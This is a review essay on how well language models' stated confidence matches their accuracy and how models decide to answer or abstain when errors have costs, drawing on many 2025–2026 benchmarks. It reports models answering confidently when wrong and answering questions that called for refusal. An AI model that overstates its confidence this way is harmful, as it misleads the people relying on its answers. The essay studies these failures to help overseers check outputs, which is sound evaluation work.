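| Average stated confidence | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Errors implied by the confidences | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Actual errors | 5 | 21 |
| 95% interval for the error rate | 2.2% to 11.5% | 11.4% to 24.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made about eleven times as many errors as its confidences implied. Fable 5 made almost exactly the implied number, but an overseer with a 2% error threshold still shouldn't accept all of its answers with confidences from 90% to 100%, because about 5% of them are wrong. She might be able to accept the answers at 99%, but the error rate for the whole group doesn't show whether those meet her threshold.

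*EarthRecord* (2026) tested newer models on 226 questions about changes in land use, which they had to answer from satellite records. It also reports stated confidence, and gives accuracy separately for high-confidence and low-confidence answers:

| Model | Share of answers at high confidence | Right among them | Share at low confidence | Right among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36.5% | 99.5% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
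| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 98.9% | 5.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% | 4.3% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 37.4% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

An overseer with a 2% error threshold could accept the high-confidence answers from Terra and Astra without checking them, which would save her more than a third of the checks. Sol's high-confidence answers are slightly too risky for that threshold. Opus 5.5 made no errors at high confidence, but it used high confidence so rarely that she would save almost no checks.

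The confidences of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separated right from wrong answers equally well, both with an ROC area of 0.79. The models differ mainly in how they use the confidence scale, so an overseer with enough past results could set a lower cut-off for Opus and check fewer answers. The error rates are less certain than they look, though, because the models answered the same 226 questions repeatedly.

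#### Shares of the wrong total

Other studies count confident errors as a share of *all* answers. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked AI products to answer each legal case and rate their confidence out of 10. ChatGPT, using GPT-5.2, gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7% of all cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 31.7% for Meta AI.

These figures don't give the error rate among confident answers, which also depends on how many answers were confident. If a model is confidently wrong in 5% of all cases, its confident answers are wrong half the time if they make up 10% of cases, but only about 6% of the time if they make up 80%. The figures are still enough to rule out some policies. If an overseer accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 9 and loses 50 on each error, ChatGPT's confident errors, at 6.7% of all cases, would alone cost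 her an average of 3.35 per case, more than the 1 per case it would cost to check everything.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports its results in the same way. Models named the author of a text and stated their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of all its answers, against 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The paper also plots accuracy against confidence, but its top group covers 90% to 100%, which is again too wide for a 2% threshold.

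*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that 72% of the 167 wrong answers from six companies' models had a stated confidence above 80. This figure can't show whether confident answers are reliable, because it covers only wrong answers.

### Which models are overconfident?

Recent Claude models have been underconfident on several tests, and DeepSeek's models overconfident. When naming authors, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right only 5% of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match three answers to their authors, one of whom was 17, and found the same pattern:

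| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The test used only three answers, which each model matched many times, so its results are weak evidence about other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here, but in the agent test its highest confidences were badly overconfident. A near-zero average gap between confidence and accuracy on one task is therefore no reason to trust a model's highest confidences on another.

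Models can also assign high confidence to answers they have made up. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that confidence was usually lower for invented answers than for correct ones, but often still high. For one DeepSeek model set to use little reasoning, average confidence was nearly the same for both.

### Calibration on hard questions

The most widely followed calibration figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its leaderboard uses models' stated confidence to calculate root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, but it has the same limitation. System A scores 1.8 percentage points and System B 8.9.

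When the test first came out, every model had a calibration error above 80 points and an accuracy below 10%. In April 2025, Han, in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (2025), reported significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists results as of May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
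| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |

Scale Labs has since listed a model with 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39. The lowest calibration error on its leaderboard is 20, for a model with 46.5% accuracy.

Part of this progress comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that states 95% confidence on every question has a calibration error of 87 percentage points if it is right 8% of the time, but 49 if it is right 46% of the time. The leaderboard doesn't break the results down by confidence, so it can't show how often the most confident answers are wrong.

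The test also exaggerates overconfidence because the organizers accepted a question only if several leading models got it wrong or, on multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. This is like judging a forecaster on a collection of known failures. The effect should be strongest for models similar to the ones that screened the questions, and weaker for newer ones. CAIS still uses miscalibration on this test as one of six measures in an index of risky behavior, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

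*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller test, avoids this kind of selection. It asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for an exact word from a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time.

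ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Opus 4.6 the best calibrated model, although it was underconfident on all four types of question. Brier scores also reward accuracy, which makes comparisons with people misleading. A human volunteer scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating that confidence for every answer. Its Brier skill, the improvement over that baseline, is 28%. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which gives a baseline of 0.208 and a skill of 50%. Relative to their base rates, this one person's confidences were therefore much more informative than Gemini's. The paper shows accuracy at each confidence level only for the best and worst models, so we can't see how accurate the other 13 were when they were highly confident.

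More reasoning doesn't always make a model's confidence more trustworthy. GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before and after solving a problem. On logic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was much less well calibrated after solving the problem than before, even though the second estimate took more computation.

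### How training changes confidence

Developers first train language models to predict text, then train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that the GPT-4 report showed this second stage, called post-training, can damage calibration. They say that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves.

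The two stages reward different things. The first uses the log score on the next token, which is a proper scoring rule. If answer A is right in 70% of similar cases, the model does best by giving A a probability of 70%. Now suppose later training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers A with probability s, and B is right in the other 30% of cases, its expected reward is

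0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s,

which is highest when it always answers A. The token probability of A then rises to 100%, and repeated answers always agree, but A is still right only 70% of the time. Real post-training is more complicated, but this incentive can make both signals overconfident. It gives the stated percentage no reason to be right or wrong, because the reward ignores it. That may help explain why, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities.

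Post-training can also affect a model's confidence in its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. An overseer who asks a model to review its earlier answer might therefore get a less inflated confidence estimate by presenting that answer as someone else's.

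Overconfidence in token probabilities is often easy to reduce. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, trained Qwen2-7B, a small and fairly old open model, on six multiple-choice tests. On a set of difficult school science questions, it was right 87% of the time, with an ECE of 0.13. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.04 and the average log score from 2.08 to 0.50 without changing any answers. The drop in the log score suggests that the original model had given some right answers almost no probability, but neither ECE nor the average log score shows how often the model's most confident answers were wrong.

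Combining the model's outputs with those of a smaller model further improved the log score in all 18 pairings of method and test, because the second model added information that no rescaling of the first could provide. A few hundred labelled examples were usually enough to fit the combination.

#### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers could also make the stated confidence part of the reward. Suppose a model gets 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence q. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

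p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The best strategy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. The 1 for a right answer is necessary because a model judged by the Brier score alone could get a perfect result by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

Replacing the Brier score with the log score brings this problem back. An absurd answer given at 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, gets 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The absurd answer gets a higher reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

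The Brier version's own weakness is that it barely penalizes slight overconfidence near 100%. System A states 99% for answers that are right 95% of the time, which adds only 0.04² = 0.0016 to its average loss on those answers, compared with about 0.04 under the log score. Training with the Brier score could therefore improve calibration overall while doing little about the errors that harm an overseer most.

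### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting contests avoid faulty answer keys because events settle the questions. The outcome also can't be in a model's training data if the event hasn't happened yet. Organizers commonly use proper scoring rules.

Forecasting models can be badly overconfident. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined 3,020 forecasts by a model with about 8 billion parameters. The model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above that. Forecasts made with 75% confidence came true only 44% of the time. Those made with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time, so their error rate was 30%, more than four times the 7% implied by the stated confidence.

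The researchers also trained a probe on the model's activations. The probe and the stated confidence had almost the same ROC area, about 0.76, but the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. An overseer with enough past outcomes could probably get much of that improvement by replacing each stated confidence with the past accuracy of answers given at that confidence. However, this might fail on new kinds of questions. On questions from Sky Sports, which differed from the original set, the probe's ECE rose only to 0.064, while the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178.

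### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model can be right on almost every easy question and still be too unreliable to leave unchecked. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this with 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four closely related tasks. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They were consistently right, across repeated attempts, on an average of only 85.8% of families of related prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. A drop of this size is not surprising, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

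Each family began with a prompt that at least one of five leading models had failed on, so these error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. For questions like these, an error rate of 2% to 4% is at or above the threshold for checking for an overseer who loses 50 on a missed error. She can leave answers unchecked only if she has some way to identify the likely errors.

Kelly and colleagues don't report confidences, but their results suggest two ways to find wrong answers. The best five models succeeded at least once in every family, so many of their failures were probably intermittent, and asking the same question again might expose them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text, so an overseer with limited time could start by checking answers about pictures.

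## Do language models answer, abstain and act sensibly when told what errors cost?

A language model can answer a question or abstain. When told the penalty for an error, models change how often they abstain, but often by too little, and some small models change it in the wrong direction.

### Confidence targets

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

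Its remedy is to add a confidence target, t, to every question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is above t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average, one with a 90% chance gains nothing, and one with an 80% chance loses 1 point. (The paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

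The overseer who loses 50 on a missed error and pays 1 for a check has a confidence target of 98%. Compared with checking, accepting a right answer saves her 1 and accepting a wrong one costs her 49 more, and 0.98/0.02 = 49. If Systems A and B answered only when their stated confidence exceeded the target, they would get these average scores per question:

| Target | Penalty for an error | System A | System B |
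|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 98% | 49 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

At the 98% target, A would do better by never answering.

Some school and university entrance exams have penalized errors for years, but telling a language model the penalty is newer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call this an "open rubric". They argue that nobody can agree on one correct penalty for all uses, but that a test can fairly judge a model by whatever penalty the test states. They also show that a penalty is equivalent to a reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.9, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

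The problem with accuracy shows up in the results of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Without a stated rubric, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it usually declined to answer. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%.

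#### Do models follow the target?

Kalai and colleagues then gave the same questions to four leading models of the time, with and without a stated rubric. These are the scores when an error costs 1 point, so that answering pays above 50%:

| Model | Rubric not stated | Rubric stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

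Every model scored higher when the prompt included the rubric, and all of them abstained more as the target rose. But they didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of a model's answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 90%. All four models now have successors, which may do better.

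One simple precaution was to have the model answer twice, compare its answers, and abstain if they disagreed. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score under the stated penalty of 1 from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who selects models by accuracy would therefore reject the precaution, while one who uses the open rubric would adopt it.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found similar behavior in a smaller model, Gemma 27B. When given no threshold, the model generally answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the instructions included a threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose.

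### Benchmarks that deduct points

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on business, law, health and other fields. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the score as right answers minus wrong answers, as a percentage of all questions. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so the implied confidence target is 50%. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, describes admitting ignorance as better than a wrong answer but doesn't specify how much better.

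Scores on *AA-Omniscience* have risen quickly. In the original tests, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results on the new version aren't comparable with these.

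Fable 5.1 scored 43 by getting 67% of the questions right, which implies that it got about 24% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same answers would have scored about −5. But Fable might decline more often if told about that penalty, so this doesn't show how it would behave.

The leaderboard also lists a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0, so the rate means little without the number of right answers.

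*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a harsher penalty of 4 points, which sets the target at 80%. It tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, without telling them about the penalty, to see how cautious they are as sold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the case for this kind of test, because real users rarely state a confidence threshold and a model then has to judge for itself how serious an error would be.

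### UtilityBench

A single penalty for the whole test treats a wrong date in a quiz like a wrong dose of medicine. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each of 15,000 questions its own cost. Half the questions are answerable and come from 17 existing datasets. The other half call for a refusal, for example because they leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. There are four possible outcomes:

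| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Question is answerable | +1 if right, −L if wrong | −C_R |
| Question calls for refusal | −L | +1 |

Here L is the cost of an error on that question, and C_R is the price of refusing unnecessarily, which leaves the user to find help elsewhere. If a question is answerable and the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L and refusing is worth −C_R. The model should therefore answer when

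p ≥ (L − C_R)/(1 + L).

If refusing carried no penalty, this threshold would be L/(1 + L), the same as for a confidence target with penalty L. Lei and colleagues set the refusal cost, C_R, to 2 in their main tests, so the threshold for an error cost of 14.56 is 12.56/15.56, or about 81%. The median question has an error cost of 2, which makes its threshold 0, so even a wild guess is no worse than refusing.

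That rule assumes the model knows the question is answerable. If it thinks there is a chance u that the question calls for refusal, refusing is worth u − (1 − u)C_R, and the threshold rises to

(L − C_R + u(1 + C_R))/(1 + L),

where p is now the overall chance that an answer earns the point. For the median question and an even chance that it is unanswerable, the threshold rises from 0 to 50%. Recognizing unanswerable questions therefore matters a great deal on this benchmark.

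#### Where the costs come from

To set the costs, language models compared four questions at a time and chose the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it. Two models judged each group, and other models also judged it if the first two disagreed. A statistical model then turned about 19,000 of these comparisons into a cost for every question, ranging from 0.07 to 105.

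To check the results, 25 graduate students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 questions. Their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the language models' ranking. The two rankings also tended to agree on questions from the same source, not only on broad differences such as medicine being riskier than trivia. When Lei and colleagues shuffled the models' costs within each source 9,999 times, the correlation never reached 0.71.

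This supports the order of the costs but not their sizes. The statistical model sets the ratio between two costs by how consistently judges consider one error worse than the other. If everybody agrees that a broken wrist is worse than a bruise, the fitted ratio will be very large, even if the wrist is only moderately worse. Lei and colleagues also chose the median cost of 2 themselves, based on psychological research in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

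#### Results for 20 models

To calculate their main measure, UtilityAUC, an evaluator ranks a model's responses by a score such as the model's confidence. The evaluator then keeps the highest-ranked responses, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the utility. Repeating this step for every possible number of kept responses gives a curve. UtilityAUC is the area under it, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. A heavily penalized error near the top of the ranking lowers the area most because it stays in almost every selection.

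In the main comparison, all models ran with little or no reasoning and received a hint to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. Some of the results were:

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Refused when they should | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.813 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
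| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the 20 models on answerable questions, but it also answered many questions it should have refused. One question described a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands, gave no diagnosis, and asked which of four drugs would be best. Sol chose propranolol and lost 14.56 points, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused and gained 1.

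More reasoning made models more accurate but also more willing to answer when they shouldn't:

| Model, with reasoning turned on | Right on answerable questions | Refused when they should | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high effort) | +15.3 points | −16.0 points | +0.033 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +18.1 points | −17.2 points | +0.002 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +7.3 points | −8.5 points | −0.001 |
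| MiMo V2.5 | +13.2 points | −24.5 points | −0.057 |

These rankings were fairly stable when the penalty for refusing was between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially at 16 and above, where models that answer more readily, such as Sol, moved up. They also reflect a test in which models should refuse half the questions, probably a much larger share than in most users' questions.

The main results also leave out the models' confidence. Lei and colleagues scored every answer 1 and every refusal 0, because they couldn't get internal confidences from commercial models and worried that asking for a confidence would change the models' behavior. The rankings therefore reflect which questions models chose to answer, not whether they could tell their safer answers from their riskier ones. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, ranking responses by stated confidence raised UtilityAUC for all five models,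 by 0.03 to 0.04 with the hint and by about 0.06 without it. Ranking them by agreement among repeated answers raised it little or lowered it.

The models were also not told the costs. One experiment prompted them to assess the consequences of an error before deciding whether to answer. Compared with the plain hint, this raised UtilityAUC for DeepSeek V4 Flash from 0.727 to 0.749 but lowered it for the other three models, including Qwen3.7 Plus, which fell from 0.768 to 0.666. The test can't distinguish whether those three assessed the consequences poorly or failed to act on their assessments. A cleaner test would state the costs and ask for both a probability and a decision.

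### A shifting belief or a contradictory action

Yamin and colleagues ran such a test on six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They took ten cases from each of 20 datasets on subjects such as loans, illness and equipment failure, and described each case in words. They combined every case with five pairs of error costs, which set the threshold for acting at 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% or 91%. They also worded the same choice in eight ways, for example as a protective measure, an insurance policy or a bet.

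The researchers first asked for the probability of the event without mentioning any decision, and averaged five replies. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence along with the costs, and asked for a probability and an action. Comparing the replies can reveal two failures. Suppose a model estimates a 5% chance that a student will drop out, and the threshold for offering support is 9%. If it raises its estimate to 20% when given the costs, and then offers support, the action fits the new estimate, but the estimate shouldn't have changed. If it keeps its estimate at 5% and offers support anyway, the action contradicts the estimate.

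If a belief rises with the stakes, the costs can be counted twice, once in the belief and again in the decision, as with the adjusted probabilities that Yang and Bi proposed. The measure used here records the size of the shift but not its direction, so it doesn't show how often this happened. It allows for random variation between replies. If beliefs differ by 13 percentage points on average, and chance alone would produce a difference of 5, the excess shift is √(13² − 5²) = 12 points.

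| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that contradict the stated belief | Between a quarter and a half | Fewer for every model, but still 16% to 43% with unfamiliar kinds of wording |
| Shift in belief beyond chance | 16 to 24 points | 2 to 12 points |

These figures are for models that replied immediately. When the three most capable models reasoned first, their contradictions fell to between 5% and 8%, even without training. Reasoning helped less with their beliefs, which shifted by 10 to 27 points across all six models when they reasoned or saw a worked example. After training, the same three models contradicted themselves on fewer than 2% of decisions with familiar wording. But with unfamiliar kinds of wording, two of them and one of the smaller models did worse than before training.

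The training examples paired each model's own original belief with the action that belief implied. They trained the model to act consistently with its beliefs but gave it no information about whether those beliefs were right. A trained model that thinks every borrower has a 2% chance of default will lend accordingly, and will keep losing money if the true rate is 20%.

The two improvements also weakened under different changes. With new wordings, contradictions rose but shifts in belief hardly increased. On new subjects, shifts in belief were two to three times as large, while contradictions hardly increased. A developer who tests only new wordings or only new subjects could therefore miss one of these failures.

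#### Missing costs

Sometimes a model should ask for more information. In half the cases, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. Before training, models that replied immediately were right about which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model was right in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%.

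Learning to look for missing costs made the models worse at deciding. The best setup used one trained model to look for missing costs and passed complete cases to another trained only to decide. This setup got between 88% and 99% of cases entirely right for five of the six models.

Larger models are probably better at all of this. Yamin and colleagues say earlier studies found leading models imperfect but fairly coherent. Their own results matter most for organizations that run small models on their own computers, for privacy or to save money.

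### Costs in a medical prediction

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, looked inside models to see where such decisions go wrong. They described 768 women from a well-known diabetes dataset to four older models, two from the Qwen-2.5 family and two from the Llama-3.1 family, and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. In the prompt, they stated how much worse it was to miss a future patient than to flag a healthy woman, or the reverse. They used 11 ratios between 20:1 and 1:20, in three wordings.

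Every model's internal activations contained the information needed for a good decision. A simple probe of these activations separated women with and without diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.83. Another probe identified which error the prompt had described as worse, although in the early layers it may only have detected differences in wording.

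The answers often did not reflect this information. The model should lean further towards "high" when missing a patient becomes 20 times as bad as a false alarm instead of twice as bad, and further towards "low" when a false alarm becomes 20 times as bad as missing a patient instead of twice as bad. The answers shifted in both correct directions for only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. These were the two larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, with the original wording. Both failed with the other two wordings.

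In many of the failures, the models seemed to react to the size of the number, whichever error it described. With one of the other wordings, for instance, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B moved towards "low" when the number rose from 2 to 20, even when it described how much more serious a missed diagnosis was. Even when a model moved in the right direction, the change could be small. With the original wording, making a missed diagnosis ten times as serious only about doubled the odds that Llama-3.1-70B answered "high", although it should lower the odds at which a doctor acts by a factor of ten. Liu and colleagues tested the direction and order of the changes and left their size for later work.

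When no error costs were stated, the four models still acted as if missing a patient were much worse than a false alarm, and flagged between 51% and 72% of the women who didn't have diabetes. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to a cheap follow-up test, but not if it leads to a treatment with serious side effects.

The study used one small dataset and models that are now old, and the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Reasoning might have helped, since it removed most contradictory actions in the more capable small models in Yamin and colleagues' tests. The probes also can't show what causes the failures, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answer.

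### Why confidence and action need separate tests

A model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have no calibration error, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it should have abstained.

System B shows how much this can lower a score. Suppose its developer corrects the 80% confidences to 70%, so that B is perfectly calibrated, and then gives it the 98% target. If B answers only when its confidence is above the target, it scores 0.10 per question. If it ignores the target and answers all 10,000 questions, it scores (7,580 − 2,420 × 49)/10,000 = −11.1 per question. A calibration test would give the same result in both cases. System A has the opposite fault. It could act consistently on its stated confidences and still score −0.30, because the answers it gives at 99% confidence are right only 95% of the time.

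A developer can use the same questions to test a model's calibration and its choice of actions. To test calibration, the developer asks for the model's confidence before mentioning any costs and compares it with the outcomes. The developer then asks again with several different costs and wordings to see whether the confidence stays the same and whether the action changes at the right threshold. A model that acts on its own has to pass both tests, but an overseer who applies the threshold herself can skip the test of actions, provided she gets the confidence before the model learns the costs.

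## Which measure suits an overseer who can check only some answers?

An overseer who can't check every answer needs a measure that matches how she chooses which ones to check. If she knows the cost of a check (C) and the loss from an uncaught error (L), she can check every answer whose chance of error is above C/L. She may instead know C and L only roughly, or have time for only a fixed number of checks.

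Selective prediction means accepting the confident answers and declining the rest or passing them on. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of answers accepted and selective risk as the error rate among them. Lowering the confidence cut-off raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible cut-off.

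If the overseer accepts only the answers with 99% confidence, coverage is 20% for both systems, and selective risk is 5% for System A and 1% for System B. If she accepts everything, the risk is 17% for A and 24.2% for B. In between, she would also accept some of the answers with 80% confidence, picking them at random because their confidences are all the same. The two risk curves cross at 28% coverage, with B safer below that point and A safer above it.

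The usual summary is the area under this curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better, and the AURC is 0.122 for A and 0.149 for B. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses a version that subtracts the area a perfect ranking would have, giving 0.106 for A and 0.117 for B. A scores better on both versions because they mostly reflect coverages above 28%, which an overseer with a 2% threshold would never choose.

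AURC also gives errors different weights, though nobody chose them. In a set of ten answers, an error in the most confident answer adds 29 times as much to the area as an error in the least confident one. These weights depend only on the answer's rank, so they ignore what the error would cost. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get their third and ninth most confident answers wrong. The first system has a wrong birthday in third place and a wrong drug dose in ninth, and the second has the reverse. An overseer who accepts the top five answers accepts the wrong dose only from the second system, yet the two risk-coverage curves are identical. Lei and colleagues prove this in general, and also show that AURC can give the better score to the system that does worse on UtilityAUC, their cost-based measure.

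### A known threshold

When the overseer knows C and L, one point on the risk-coverage curve is enough to give her average cost per answer:

C × (1 − coverage) + L × coverage × selective risk.

With C = 1 and L = 50, this gives costs of 1.3 for A and 0.9 for B. Accepting some answers has a lower cost than checking everything only if selective risk is below C/L.

She should also look at the signed gap between accuracy and confidence among the accepted answers, because it helps explain a bad result. A's gap of −4 points shows overconfidence, which recalibration can correct. A high cost with no gap would mean the system doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

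Some organizations would rather limit selective risk than assign a cost to errors. But a 2% limit on selective risk differs from a 2% threshold, because the limit applies to the average error rate of the accepted answers. B's 2,000 answers at 99% are wrong 1% of the time, so a 2% limit also allows about 71 of its answers at 80%. Those are wrong 30% of the time, so accepting one costs 15 on average, while checking it costs 1.

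*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* measures how closely a system keeps to a chosen error rate. It tunes the cut-off for accepting answers to each of a series of target error rates, then averages the absolute difference between each target and the actual error rate among accepted test answers. This target calibration error suits an overseer better than ECE because it counts only accepted answers, but it penalizes an error rate below the target as much as one equally far above it.

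### An error budget for automatic decisions

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested how often such limits hold for software that has to decide without human help, such as a filter that allows or blocks prompts. The filter blocks uncertain cases. Its error budget is the largest acceptable share of harmful prompts among those it allows. For a filter that discards search results, the budget is the largest acceptable share of relevant documents among those discarded.

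The study tested typed decision models, such as Jev and GPT-6-Luna, and specialist models on six datasets covering content moderation, agent safety and document filtering, for 47 pairings of model and dataset. Messoudi and Mansar set six error budgets between 5% and 50% and chose the threshold in three ways. The simplest uses the model's score directly, so a 5% budget allows every prompt with a stated risk below 5%. Another uses a threshold that kept the error rate within budget on past cases.

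The third, Learn Then Test, tests a list of thresholds fixed in advance, starting with the strictest. For each one, it calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate equaled the budget. If that probability is at most 10%, it accepts the threshold and tests the next. It stops at the first failure and uses the most permissive threshold it has accepted.

| Method | Settings with a measurable result (of 282) | Over budget | Average excess |
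|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the score | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Stay within budget on past cases | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
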